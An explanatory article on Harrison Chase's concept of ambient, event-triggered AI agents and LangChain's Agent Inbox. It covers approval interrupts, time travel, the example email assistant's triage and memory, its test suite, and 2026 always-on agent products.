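# Harrison Chase's ambient agents and the Agent Inbox

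## What an ambient agent is and how it differs from a chatbot

An ambient agent is an AI program that starts work in response to an event, such as an incoming email, without waiting for a person to type a message. It runs in the background and contacts its user only when it has something to report, ask or propose. Harrison Chase, co-founder and chief executive of the software company LangChain, described the idea in January 2025 along with the Agent Inbox, a screen that collects these agents' messages to their users.

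LangChain makes tools for developers who build AI agents. Several are free, including LangGraph, a framework for agents that save their state between steps. The company's revenue comes from LangSmith, a paid suite for building and monitoring agents. In November 2026 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $3 billion, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*. Chase has a commercial interest in ambient agents because an agent that runs unattended needs more supporting software than a chatbot does. Something has to start it, its state has to survive a pause of hours or days, and developers need a record of what it did. LangChain supplies all of this, and Chase's announcement has a section on the LangGraph features that, he tells developers, "you probably don't want to build yourself". The announcement is therefore partly a sales pitch, which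 doesn't make its argument wrong but does matter wherever LangChain's own experience is the only evidence.

### Agents, tool calls and event streams

In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, Chase described an agent as a language model that decides the control flow of an application. The model picks each next step, whereas an ordinary program follows an order that a programmer fixed in advance. A language model by itself only produces text, so it acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function with stated arguments. For example, an email agent might output the name of a "send email" function along with a recipient, a subject and a text. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to pick another step. This loop continues until the model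 determines that the task is finished.

A chatbot and an ambient agent can run on the same core loop. *Building always-on agents* (2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, says that background agents differ from other agents in the architecture around that loop, including what starts them. A chatbot waits for a person to message it, whereas any event in an ambient agent's event stream, such as an incoming email or a new support ticket, can start the agent.

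### The definition and where it came from

In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025) defines ambient agents as agents that "listen to an event stream and act on it accordingly", possibly handling more than one event at once. He contrasts them with ChatGPT and similar products, which do nothing until a person opens the interface and writes a message, so every task takes some effort from the person before the agent starts. A person can also hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how much agents can do for them. Chase therefore argues that human messages should not be the only trigger and that several agents should be able to run simultaneously.

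The most important part of this definition is the trigger. Parallel running is allowed but not required, so an agent that worked through emails one by one would still qualify. The complaint behind parallel running is also the weaker one, since anybody can open a second chat window, as Chase later conceded. Running for a long time in the background isn't enough to make an agent ambient. Chase has said that deep research, a chatbot feature that works on a single question for a long time, "isn't exactly an ambient agent", presumably because a person starts it. His requirement about triggers puts the word "solely" in brackets, which leaves room for agents that also take messages.

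This emphasis on triggers was new in 2025. Chase (2024) first wrote about ambient agents in August 2024, when he asked in *UX for Agents, Part 2* what would happen if an AI could just work in the background. He gave two reasons to want this. People tolerate longer completion times when they aren't watching an agent, so the agent can work more carefully, and many agents can handle many tasks at once. His argument did not involve event streams. His example of a product with a similar interface was Devin, an AI software engineer that works for long stretches and lets its user inspect each step. The January 2025 post replaced the argument about time with one about who starts the work.

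In a May 2025 talk at AI Ascent, a conference run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Chase compared chat agents and ambient agents on four points (recorded in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*).

| | Chat agent | Ambient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person's message | An event in the background |
| Number running at once | Usually one, perhaps a few in separate windows | As many as there are events, potentially thousands |
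| Tolerated delay | Short, because the user is waiting | Much longer, because nobody is waiting |
| Interface | A chat window | An open question; Chase's answer is the Agent Inbox |

One disadvantage of an ambient agent is that it may start, work and finish without the user knowing, whereas a chatbot's user at least knows that it is running.

An ambient agent can do more than a chatbot before responding because its users tolerate longer delays. Tool calls mostly happen in sequence, since the model has to read one result before it can choose the next call. If each round takes five seconds, the agent can complete three rounds before a chat user loses patience at fifteen seconds, or 720 if the user checks back an hour later. Chase puts the limit for chat at one tool call, maybe two, before the wait becomes a problem. With more time, a developer can also add a planning step, in which the model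 writes out what it intends to do, and a reflection step, in which it checks and corrects its own draft. The user sees no output from these steps, and each requires at least one more call to the model, which would feel like lag in a chat.

More steps also mean more chances to go wrong. If errors are independent and go uncaught, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes three steps without a mistake about 97% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. Reflection can correct some of these errors. Chase told the Sequoia Capital audience that these long-running agents "can often mess up", and gave this as a reason developers need to see what the agents are doing, which is what LangSmith is for.

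### What starts the agent

The way an agent finds out about an event determines how late it reacts and how much it costs to run.

The fastest method is a push. When an email arrives, the mail service sends an automatic message, known as a webhook, to the agent's software, and the agent starts at once. Nothing runs between events. But events tend to arrive in bursts, which can cause problems. Anthropic warns developers against letting every source call the agent directly, because two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. It recommends having every source write its events to a durable list, usually a database table, from which a separate worker program picks them up. Anthropic calls this list an "event inbox". It holds events waiting for the agent, whereas Chase's Agent Inbox holds requests waiting for a person.

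Instead of waiting for a push, the software can check for events itself. A cron job, a command that a computer runs at set times, might check for new mail every ten minutes. This is simple to build, but it adds a delay of up to ten minutes and uses some computation on checks that find nothing. According to Chase, many ambient agents run on a schedule like this, so "listening" to an event stream often means checking it periodically.

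A heartbeat is a looser kind of schedule, in which a timer wakes the agent at regular intervals and the model decides whether anything needs doing. The blog gu-log (2026) describes an example with OpenClaw, a personal agent program. Its author chose a 50-minute interval, or 28 or 29 wake-ups a day, so that the agent would see any new development within the hour. The agent does nothing on most wake-ups, but each one still requires loading its context and running the model. The author estimates that this costs far less than carrying out a task. Shorter intervals cost more, since a five-minute heartbeat means 288 wake-ups a day. Developers can reduce the cost by having a plain script check for work first and wake the model only if it finds some.

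Another blog, proactive-agents.pages.dev (2026), objects that heartbeat agents still poll, and so act on an outdated snapshot, and concludes that push always beats polling. Push is faster, but it isn't always better, because it notifies an agent only when something happens. A good assistant should also notice when something has *not* happened, such as when a client hasn't replied or a form is still unsigned the day before it is due. A timer can catch these cases, and Anthropic's guide accordingly treats timers as a separate component from the event inbox.

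Whatever the trigger, the agent is idle most of the time. Anthropic points out that "always on" describes the user's experience, not the program. When an event arrives, the agent does its work, saves a record for next time, and stops. Between runs it processes no text and incurs no model fees.

### Ambient does not mean autonomous

What starts an agent is a separate question from how much it may do alone. A programmer can start a coding agent by hand and let it run without approvals, while an email agent can start by itself and still wait for approval before sending each message. Chase has insisted on this distinction from the beginning. His January 2025 post says that ambient agents are not necessarily completely autonomous, and he said in the talk that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous".

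Agent designs keep a person involved in two standard ways. In a human-in-the-loop design, the agent stops at certain points and waits for someone's answer or approval. Chase's example is an agent that refunds customers who email in, because a company would want a person to approve some of the refunds, at least at first. In a human-on-the-loop design, the agent keeps running, and a person can watch its steps, pause it and correct it.

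In August 2024 Chase presented the move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" as the way to build trust in background agents. If an agent made a bad choice at step 4 of 10, its user should be able to go back to step 4 and fix it. He described three ways to fix a faulty tool call. The user can write the correct call, and the agent continues as if it had produced that call. The user can explain what was wrong and have the agent try again with the failed attempt still in its context. Or the user can change the agent's instructions or saved state and rerun from that step, so the agent has no record of the mistake.

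When nobody is paying attention, an agent that waits for approval gets stuck, which is annoying but safe, while an agent that a person can watch but doesn't have to approve goes ahead even when it is wrong. That is a real weakness of the on-the-loop design, because the main attraction of this software is that nobody has to watch it. Chase's later accounts lean toward keeping a human in the loop. The August post already had the agent ask for help when stuck, and by January 2025 he was using "human-in-the-loop" for all contact between agent and person. In the talk, the term even covers the ability to rewind to an earlier step, which he calls "time travel".

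### Proactive and always-on agents in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 some of the largest technology companies were offering background agents to the public, usually calling them "proactive" or "always-on". Meta launched Muse in September, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Muse can send an email or book travel, and once a user has shared a longer-term goal, it draws up a plan and continues working on its own, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though having an account doesn't mean a user has given Muse access to their inbox. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler is enthusiastic about these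 assistants but still thinks most people have "absolutely no idea what to do with them" (*Profoundly Proactive*, 2026).

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released agents called Dots three weeks after Muse. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Individual users initially needed a $100 plan, but on December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to people who pay $20 a month. Forlini (2026) connects the delay to computing costs in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A month before the change, an OpenAI executive had called the feature "compute-heavy", and the company has since begun to route Dots' tasks to cheaper models. A user who isn't waiting doesn't mind if an agent takes hundreds of steps, but the computing for those steps still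 costs money.

Explanations for the timing differ. Anthropic attributes the "resurgence" of always-on agents largely to better models, which judge more reliably when to check in with the user and have made long tasks much cheaper. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with a saving of 40% on typical work. Siegler gives most of the credit to the startup Instinct, whose assistant messaged users unprompted from the outset, and some to OpenClaw. The question of when software should interrupt a person is much older. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of the field, traces it to research from 1999 to 2017 that calculated with some rigor how disruptive an interruption is but had no capable agent to apply the results to. Chase's posts came before Muse and Dots, but that doesn't show that they influenced either product.

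Chase has adopted the newer vocabulary himself. In *New context engineering challenges in late 2026*, Chase (2026) reports that every agent builder he had spoken to in recent months was thinking about "proactive, always on, goal-oriented agents". He writes that these agents either listen to event feeds, for which he links to his 2025 post, or wake up on a heartbeat. This category is broader than the ambient agents of 2025, which reacted to events, because an agent with a goal and a heartbeat can also find work to do when no event has occurred.

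The commercial versions limit what the agent may do alone. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that a Dot can read but not change anything when it does research that nobody asked for. Keverenge notes that Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions.

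## How an agent asks, and how the Agent Inbox works

An ambient agent usually has no conversation open when it needs something from its user, so its developer must decide when the agent contacts the user and where the message appears. In his January 2025 post, Chase names three occasions for contact (notify, question and review) and proposes showing the messages in the Agent Inbox.

### Notify, question and review

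An agent notifies its user when something important comes up that the agent can't handle. Chase's example is a request to sign a document through Docusign. The agent can't sign for him, but he should know about the request.

An agent asks a question when it is missing information. If an email invites Chase to a conference, the agent can't know whether he wants to go unless its instructions cover his preferences. Chase thinks the agent should ask him, as a human assistant would, rather than guess.

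The agent asks for review when it has already chosen a specific action that is risky enough to need a check. For an outgoing email, the agent writes a draft, and Chase can approve it, edit it himself or tell the agent what to change.

The model decides whether to notify the user or ask a question. It has to judge that an email matters, which Chase's assistant does in a sorting step called triage, or recognise that it lacks a fact. Chase suggests hard-coding review for dangerous actions, so that every call to the "send email" tool stops for approval however confident the model is. If the model wrongly concludes that Chase would love to attend the conference, it won't ask him, but its acceptance will still reach him as a draft. Hard-coded review only covers actions, so it can't catch the mistake if the model dismisses an important email as junk and makes no tool call.

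### Why LangChain moved from Slack to an inbox

In August 2024, Chase's email assistant sent him questions through Slack, a workplace messaging app, and he answered in the same thread. He only had to give his opinion. For example, if he said he didn't want to go to a conference, the agent would write the polite refusal.

Slack was convenient because LangChain's staff already had it open all day. But Chase found that if he left a few requests unanswered, a backlog built up and he lost track of it. Typing a reply to a request was easy in Slack, but doing anything else with it was awkward.

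The Agent Inbox is a separate screen, so developers can add whatever buttons and panels they need. Chase describes it as a combination of an email inbox and a customer support ticketing system. Like email, it has a list of items, and clicking one opens a fuller description of the agent's request. The list shows every open request, as a ticketing system does, so an unanswered one doesn't scroll out of sight.

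The first version sorted requests only by time and served only one user. Chase promised to add sorting by priority and a way to see who each item belonged to. His August 2024 sketch of a support-style dashboard had already included priority. Without sorting by priority, a request to approve a reply to an important client can sit among trivial notifications until the user reaches it.

The name "Agent Inbox" is slightly misleading, because the messages in it are for the person. Chase wrote in 2024 that it was more accurately "an inbox for humans to assist agents on certain tasks", which he called "a bit of a chilling thought". His description is fair, since the person works through a list of tasks that the agents write.

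### The request and the four replies

LangChain's *Agent Inbox* (2024), the guide published with the open-source code, sets out the format that a request must follow.

| Field | What it holds | Example for an outgoing email |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The name of the proposed action, which the inbox shows as a heading | "Send email" |
| Arguments | The details of the tool call | Recipient, subject and text |
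| Description | Optional background or instructions for the person | The message that the draft answers |
| Permitted replies | An on/off setting for each of four replies | All four on |

The four replies are accept, edit, response and ignore. Accept returns the proposed action unchanged, and edit returns it with the person's changes. Response returns the text the person typed, and ignore returns an empty value.

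The format has no field for marking a request as a notification, a question or a review. The developer distinguishes them by choosing which replies to permit, and some combinations of replies suit each purpose better than others.

| | Accept | Edit | Response | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | No | No | Optional | Yes |
| Question | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

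A notification contains no proposed action, so the user has nothing to accept or edit. The user can dismiss it with ignore, or use a response to add an instruction, such as telling the sender that the signature will come tomorrow. A question needs a typed response, because "accept" doesn't answer "Do you want to go to this conference?" A review can use all four options. The sample request in LangChain's guide permits only response and ignore, so it would work for a question or a notification but not for approving an action.

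The inbox delivers the reply, but the developer's code has to act on it. If that code sends the email without checking which reply came back, pressing "ignore" won't stop the email. The sample email tool in *Interrupts*, a page of LangChain's LangGraph documentation, is safer because it sends only on explicit approval and treats every other reply as a cancellation.

### One pause, step by step

Suppose a client asks for a meeting on Thursday and the agent drafts an acceptance. If the developer requires review for outgoing email, the agent pauses for review before sending it.

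1. The model outputs a tool call to send the acceptance. No email goes out yet.
2. The program calls LangGraph's interrupt function and passes it the request.
3. LangGraph stops the run and saves its state, normally in a database, under an identifier called a thread ID.
4. The Agent Inbox fetches the request and displays it. The run waits, with no time limit.
5. The person replies. The inbox sends the reply to LangGraph with the same thread ID, and LangGraph loads the saved state.
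6. The interrupt function returns the reply to the program, which sends the email, sends an edited version or drops it.

Saving the state makes a long wait practical, because the program doesn't have to keep running and a server restart doesn't lose the draft. However, the draft can go out of date. If the user approves the acceptance on Friday, the agent will accept a meeting that was scheduled for Thursday, unless the developer has added an expiry date or a new check of the calendar.

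Pausing also gets complicated when the agent has other work running. For example, it may have sent a research task to a second agent, and the results may arrive while the first agent is waiting for approval. In November 2026, Chase listed this among the problems that neither LangChain nor the rest of the industry had a general solution for.

### The risk of repeating an action

LangGraph divides an agent's program into steps called nodes, and an interrupt can pause a run in the middle of one.

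According to LangChain, when the run resumes, the node restarts from the top rather than from the line where it paused, so any code before the interrupt runs again. If a node creates a calendar event and then asks for approval of the matching email, approving the email creates a second event.

LangChain tells developers to put actions after the interrupt, move them to a separate node, or make them idempotent, meaning that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Setting a record's status to "awaiting approval" is idempotent, while adding a new record is not.

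In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Anthony described duplicate log lines every time a run resumed. His team also had preparatory code that was meant to run exactly once before a person checked the work. Duplicate log lines are harmless, but a payment made before the interrupt would go out twice. Another forum member answered that the repetition was intentional and advised splitting the node in two. Anthony had already called that "ceremony forced by the runtime" but agreed to try it.

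The repetition can also undermine the approval. If one node both asks the model for a draft and pauses for review, the model writes a new draft when the node resumes, and it may differ from the one the person read. In the Agent Inbox format, an "accept" reply contains the action the person saw, so code can avoid this problem by sending the text from the reply.

Using several interrupts in one node can also cause errors, because LangChain matches replies to interrupts strictly by their order. If a node requests approval for each item on a list, and the list changes before the run resumes, a "yes" meant for one item can be attached to another.

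### Going back to an earlier step

An interrupt lets a person correct an action before it happens. Correcting a mistake discovered later requires time travel, which means returning to an earlier step.

Chase describes three ways to correct a wrong tool call. The Agent Inbox offers two of them before the call runs, letting the user edit the call or send a response explaining the error. Editing is exact, but the user has to know the correct arguments. Explaining the error takes less knowledge, but the model may misunderstand the explanation. The third way is to change the agent's instructions or state and rerun the step, which still requires time travel. It suits cases where the failed attempt would only distract the model.

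LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes two ways to rerun an agent from a saved point. A replay uses the saved state as it is, while a fork changes it first and continues on a new branch, leaving the original history intact. In both, LangGraph reuses the results from before the saved point and reruns everything after it, including model calls, requests to outside services and interrupts, so the agent has to ask again for any approval that comes after that point.

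Time travel rewinds LangGraph's record of the run but doesn't undo the agent's actions outside it. If the agent sent an email at step 7, returning to step 4 doesn't unsend it, and the rerun may send another. This makes time travel useful for research and drafts, where a bad intermediate step wastes only some computing, and much less useful for payments or messages, which need a review beforehand.

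### Adding live chat

In the first Agent Inbox, the agent contacted the user, the user replied, and then the user waited for the agent to make contact again. In Sequoia Capital's January 2026 podcast episode *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Chase said this worked badly for small corrections. When he was answering an email from one of the hosts, he often wanted to make several minor changes without leaving and waiting after each one.

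LangChain changed the inbox so that opening it takes the user into a chat with the agent, which Chase called "a big unlock". He said an inbox without live conversation doesn't really work at present, though it might once agents need less correction. Users switch between leaving agents to run in the background and talking to one directly when its work needs changes. He also wanted users to see the files or documents the agent is modifying, which a chat window alone doesn't show.

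Chase introduced ambient agents as an alternative to chat, so this is a notable revision. His original complaint about having to open a chat to start every task still stands, but chat turned out to be a good way to finish one. The evidence is mostly his experience with his own email, but it is easy to believe that a draft needing three small fixes is quicker to settle in one conversation than in three separate requests.

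### Approve, edit, reject and respond

LangChain has since changed the replies too. *Human-in-the-loop*, the current documentation for its ready-made approval component, lists four decisions: approve, edit, reject and respond. Approve is the old accept renamed, and edit remains. Reject skips the action and can include an explanation for the model. Respond also skips the action, but gives the model the person's message as if the tool had run successfully.

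Respond is for answering an agent's questions. A developer can give the agent an "ask user" tool that only collects a person's answer, so the answer is the tool's result. LangChain warns against using respond to refuse an action. If an agent proposes deleting a file and the user responds "No, keep it", the model receives those words as the result of a successful deletion and may continue as if the file were gone. The old "response" reply covered both answers and objections, so the developer's code had to tell them apart.

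The developer can set each tool to pause for review always, never, or only when a rule applies, such as when a database command would change data. LangChain's software checks the rule again when the agent resumes, and if the rule no longer applies, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. For example, if a rule requires approval only at night and an agent proposes a refund at 3 a.m., the refund goes through even if the reviewer rejects it at 9 a.m. A rule that depends only on the contents of the tool call avoids this problem.

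Editing a tool call can cause a similar problem, because a heavily changed call may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again. LangChain therefore advises reviewers to keep their edits small. By default, the software now adds a note that a person replaced the call on purpose and that the model should not repeat the original.

### The inbox in late 2026

The Agent Inbox now has a commercial version inside LangSmith Fleet, LangChain's product for building and managing agents without code. This version partly fills the gap that Chase acknowledged in the single-user one. According to LangChain's *Introducing LangSmith Fleet* (2026), some Fleet agents, called "Claws", use one fixed set of account credentials, and everyone who can edit one can review its actions. "Assistants" act through each user's own accounts, so their requests stay in that user's private inbox. Claws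 therefore give a team shared access to requests, but this falls short of assigning each request to a named person.

Fleet's controls are simpler than those in the developer tools. According to LangChain's documentation, the user sets each tool to "Auto" or "Ask", and when an agent pauses, the user can accept the action or reject it and say what to change. LangChain's product page, *Agents for the whole company*, also advertises editing.

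Agents are also using Slack again. In June 2026, according to LangChain's *LangSmith Fleet changelog*, paused agents began posting a notification in the Slack thread where the task started, with a link back to the agent's chat. A month later, Broekhuizen (2026), in *New in LangSmith Fleet*, described agents that ask questions and request approval in the thread itself. His reason is that the surrounding conversation and the relevant colleagues are already there. Requests should get lost less often than they used to, now that Slack is no longer the only place to find them.

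It is less clear whether the original open-source inbox is still being developed. A software catalogue dates its last change to 3 May 2025, but the catalogue last checked LangChain's repository on 22 May 2025, so it wouldn't show any later changes. The code is free to use and modify, but its request format uses the old reply names and a different structure from the current approval component. A developer who wanted to combine the two would have to translate between the formats.

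## The email assistant, from incoming message to learned preference

Along with his January 2025 post, Chase released an email assistant as a working example of an ambient agent. People could use LangChain's hosted version or download the code and run it themselves.

The hosted version was free and worked only with Google accounts. To "hire" an assistant, a user signed in to the Agent Inbox website, wrote some background about themselves and instructions for answering mail, and granted access to their email and calendar. The assistant could sort incoming mail, check the calendar, draft replies and propose meetings, but needed the user's approval before sending an email or finalising a calendar event. In its guide for early users, LangChain called the service a beta prototype and didn't guarantee to keep it running.

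The open-source version took more work to set up. SourcePulse's catalogue entry for the code, *executive-ai-assistant*, lists the required credentials from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and LangSmith, and estimates that the Google setup alone takes 15 to 30 minutes. In return, developers could change how the assistant triaged mail, used the calendar and wrote drafts.

### What the triage labels do

The assistant starts by giving each email one of three labels.

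| Label | What the assistant does with the email | What the user sees in the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Marks it as read | Nothing |
| Notify | Flags it but drafts no reply | A notification |
| Respond | Tries to draft a reply | A draft to review, or a question if the agent lacks a fact |

These labels, which sort emails, are easy to confuse with notify, question and review, Chase's three occasions for the agent to contact its user. Questions and reviews normally come from emails labelled "respond", and "ignore" leads to no contact. The hosted assistant also marks ignored emails as read, so a user who checks only unread messages won't see them. This makes a wrong "ignore" harder to notice than a bad draft.

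LangChain also built a simpler version of the assistant to teach developers. *LangChain Interrupt Conference* (Wu, 2025) describes it in notes from a LangChain event in May 2025. Its triage rules are ordinary sentences in the model's prompt. By default, the assistant ignores marketing newsletters and spam, notifies the user about things like subscription renewals and absent colleagues, and responds to direct questions and meeting requests. The model must write out its reasoning before choosing a label.

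The teaching version can connect to Gmail, where by default it checks every ten minutes for unread messages from the past hour. One release has only a placeholder where it should check whether it has already handled a message. An email that stays unread can therefore go through triage again ten minutes later, and the new run replaces the old one.

### From a meeting request to a stored preference

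Suppose Dana uses an assistant like this, and a customer emails to ask for half an hour on Thursday.

1. The model labels the email "respond", because it is a meeting request.
2. The agent checks Dana's calendar, which needs no approval, and finds that she is free at 9 a.m., 2 p.m. and 4 p.m.
3. The agent drafts a reply offering 9 a.m. and pauses for review.
4. Dana changes the time to 2 p.m. in the Agent Inbox, and the assistant sends the edited reply.
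5. A separate call to the model compares the two versions and updates Dana's stored instructions.

| Stored instruction before | Stored instruction after |
|---|---|
| When someone asks for a meeting, check the calendar and offer a free time. | When someone asks for a meeting, check the calendar and offer a free time. For customer meetings, offer an afternoon time if one is free. |

The next week, a different customer asks to meet on Wednesday, when Dana is free at 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. The prompt now includes the new instruction, so the agent offers 3 p.m., and Dana approves the draft unchanged.

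### How the assistant reads and writes its memory

The assistant "learns" through changes to its long-term memory, the stored text it carries from one run to the next. The language model itself stays the same.

The teaching version stores separate texts for its triage rules, reply preferences and calendar preferences. On the first run it saves a set of defaults, and on later runs it loads the stored text into the prompt. When the user corrects it, it sends the current text and the feedback to a model, with instructions to add new information, change only what the feedback contradicts and keep everything else. Without that last instruction, a model asked to record a preference about meeting times might rewrite the whole text and drop an older preference about sign-offs.

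The assistant learns when a user edits a draft, but not when the user approves it unchanged. BestHub's *Building a Self‑Learning LangGraph Memory System with Feedback Loops and Dynamic Prompts* describes two tests of this design. When the user accepted a 45-minute meeting and its accompanying email, every stored preference kept its default value. When the user cut the meeting to 30 minutes and edited the email, the assistant updated its calendar and reply preferences. The design is sensible because people sometimes approve a draft that is merely good enough, but the assistant will never improve for a busy user who approves everything.

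The online course *Long Term Agentic Memory with LangGraph*, which uses a similar email assistant, describes rewriting instructions as procedural memory. The other two kinds of memory it teaches are semantic memory, which holds facts about the user, and episodic memory, which gives the triage step examples such as past emails with their correct labels.

Facts can pile up, so the agent searches for them when it needs them. The lesson *Email Assistant with Semantic Memory* gives the agent one tool for managing memories and another for searching them. The search compares meanings, so a query about "meeting times" might find a note about "calls after lunch". In *State Management with Long-Term Memory Notes using OpenAI Agents SDK*, heriver summarises the objection that such searches are fragile and fail silently when the phrasing varies. Instructions always kept in the prompt avoid that problem,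 but they take up space in every run.

### How a correction can teach the wrong lesson

Dana's edit shows that she wanted 2 p.m. instead of 9 a.m., but not why. She might dislike morning meetings with customers, dislike morning meetings in general, keep Thursday mornings free, or have a dentist's appointment that isn't on her calendar. The assistant in the example guessed the first. If the real reason was the dentist, it will now steer every customer away from mornings because of one appointment.

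heriver gives a similar example from travel booking. "I want a window seat this time" should not overwrite a note that the traveller usually prefers the aisle. In that case the words "this time" are a clue, but an edited draft usually contains no such clue.

An assistant can also generalise too little. According to Blockchain.News' *LangChain Reveals Memory Architecture Behind Agent Builder Platform*, LangChain found that its agents were good at adding information to memory but struggled to consolidate it. One email assistant began listing every vendor to ignore instead of recording a general rule to ignore all cold outreach. Such a list grows with each correction but doesn't cover new vendors.

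One remedy is for the user to explain what is wrong with a draft. Editing the draft is a poor way to teach the assistant, because it has to infer the reason for the change. If Dana instead sends the draft back with the comment "I have a dentist's appointment that morning", she has to wait for a new draft, but the assistant has much less to guess.

Another remedy is to have the user review the lesson itself. LangChain's no-code agents ask for approval before changing their memory, unless the user turns this off. Blockchain.News describes this step as protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in text it will read, such as an email. The step would also let Dana reject a bad rule before it affects any drafts, but she would have one more request to answer.

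Chase argues that human review makes learning possible because it gives an agent the feedback it needs to align itself with its user. But review only provides feedback on what the agent shows the user. Ignored emails never reach the Agent Inbox, so the user can't correct the decision to ignore them there. The assistant therefore gets very little feedback on which emails it ignores, though it gets plenty on its drafts.

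### How LangChain tests the teaching version

The teaching version comes with a dataset of 16 invented emails, each with a correct label. Eight are labeled "respond", six "notify" and two "ignore". LangChain provides three kinds of test.

The triage test scores the assistant by the share of its labels that match the correct ones. Two newsletters in the test come from the same marketing team but have different correct labels: "ignore" for general company news and "notify" for the release of a new AI model. The default rules list marketing newsletters as emails to ignore, so an assistant that followed them literally would get the second one wrong.

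The tool-call test uses the eight emails that need a reply. For a request to schedule a tax call, the assistant passes if it checks the calendar, schedules the meeting, writes an email and marks the task as done. Extra tool calls don't count against it, and the test doesn't check the details of each one, so an assistant that scheduled the meeting for the wrong day would still pass.

The third test covers some of what this misses. Most emails have no single correct reply, so, as Wu notes, developers write criteria for a good reply and have a language model judge whether the assistant's reply meets them. For the tax call, one criterion is that the assistant confirms a 45-minute meeting. The reply must meet every criterion to pass.

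Under one criterion, a good response to a conference invitation expresses interest in attending. This fits poorly with Chase's own advice, which is to have the agent ask the user first.

When these tests run on the versions with human review, the test code automatically accepts every request. This makes sense for testing the agent alone, but the tests don't measure whether a person would catch a mistake. They don't measure learning either, because accepting a draft doesn't update the memory. LangChain wrote a separate prompt for testing learning, in which a model judges whether the updated preferences are more accurate than the old ones.

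LangChain's written instructions explain how to run the tests but don't give an overall score. A score would be weak evidence of how well the assistant handles real email anyway, because there are only 16 test emails and LangChain wrote them as examples. Each triage mistake lowers the score by 6.25 percentage points. Even if the emails were a random sample of someone's mail, a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 17% (at 95% confidence). The tests are useful for checking whether a code change has broken something, which is what a developer following a course needs.

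### The no-code versions of 2025 and 2026

*Introducing LangSmith’s No Code Agent Builder* (Sproul and Crowder, 2025) announced LangChain's Agent Builder in October 2025. By April 2026, Chase was calling the company's no-code platform Fleet. Its users can start from a template, so they no longer need to set up the code for an email assistant.

Memory works a little differently here, because the agent's instructions are files that it edits when a user says "instead of X, you should have done Y". In January 2026, Chase told Sequoia Capital that he also wanted a nightly process to review the day's work and update the instructions. That process could find patterns across many corrections. If Dana moved five customer meetings to the afternoon, for example, that would be much better evidence of a preference than one edit.

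LangChain's *Email Assistant* template is close to the original. It flags important messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and remembers preferences from feedback. It still asks for approval before sending or scheduling.

LangChain's *Executive Assistant* template also sends a summary of the user's calendar and inbox each morning, with research on people from outside the company attending that day's meetings. It adds calendar reminders for deadlines mentioned in emails, and stores preferences such as important senders, sign-off style and rules about what to ignore. According to its description, it "silently handles noise" and acts on meeting requests. The description doesn't mention approval, although Fleet users can require it for individual tools.

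### Chase's experience with his own assistant

The main evidence that the assistant is useful comes from Chase. In January 2025, he wrote that if someone had corresponded with him in the previous six months, there was a good chance that an AI agent had drafted the email. A year later Sonya Huang, a host of the Sequoia podcast, said that his agent had been emailing her for two years. She has firsthand experience of the agent, but she isn't a neutral witness because her firm has invested in LangChain.

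Chase lost the assistant's memory twice. The first time, he was trying to move from his original assistant to a new one in Agent Builder. The new one had the same starting prompt and tools but none of the old one's memories, and he told Sequoia Capital that "it kind of sucks now". He hadn't fully switched at that point, though he expected the new assistant to improve if he kept using it.

The second time, according to *Your harness, your memory* (Chase, 2026), Chase's Fleet assistant was accidentally deleted after it had built up several months of memory. He made a new one from the same template and found it much worse, because he had to reteach it his preferences and tone.

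The second case is better evidence because the platform and template stayed the same, which makes the missing memory the most likely explanation. In the first, Chase changed platforms as well as losing the memories, so the new software might have been partly to blame. Both cases support the claim that an assistant can learn something valuable from its user's feedback, but they also show that a user who changes products or loses their data may have to start again. Chase uses the story to argue that people should own their agents' memory, and he recommends LangChain's open-source software for this.

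Still, this is one expert user's impression of his own company's product. Chase didn't report how many drafts he approved unchanged before and after losing the memories, or how long it took to reteach the assistant. LangChain doesn't appear to have published any accuracy figures for the assistant or a study of other people using it. Chase's continued use is good evidence that the assistant saves him effort, but it doesn't show how often the assistant mislabels an email or how well it would work for someone who knows less about agents.

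## Whether human review makes background agents trustworthy

In a January 2025 post, Chase says that human review lowers the stakes of an agent's mistakes, helps agents get adopted because users trust agents that ask questions as colleagues do, and lets agents learn. The learning works only where the user sees what the agent did.

### Why a draft is safer than an action

Chase writes that an agent running in the background with full autonomy "really can't make a mistake", meaning that its user can't tolerate one. Few people would trust software that much with a database or an email to an important client. If the agent needs approval for such actions, the user can fix a bad draft in a minute instead of having to apologize to the client. The agent can then be useful without being nearly perfect, as long as checking its work takes less effort than doing the work from scratch.

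By January 2026 Chase had extended this into a view of which jobs suit agents best. He told Sequoia Capital that agents lack "nine nines of reliability" (99.9999999%) but can do a great deal of work, so they are best used to produce first drafts. A coding agent, for example, proposes a change, and a programmer reviews it before it goes live. After a system failure, an agent searches the logs and gives its findings to an engineer. Chase also mentioned the payments company Klarna, where an agent writes up a customer's case for the employee who takes over when the first automated reply fails.

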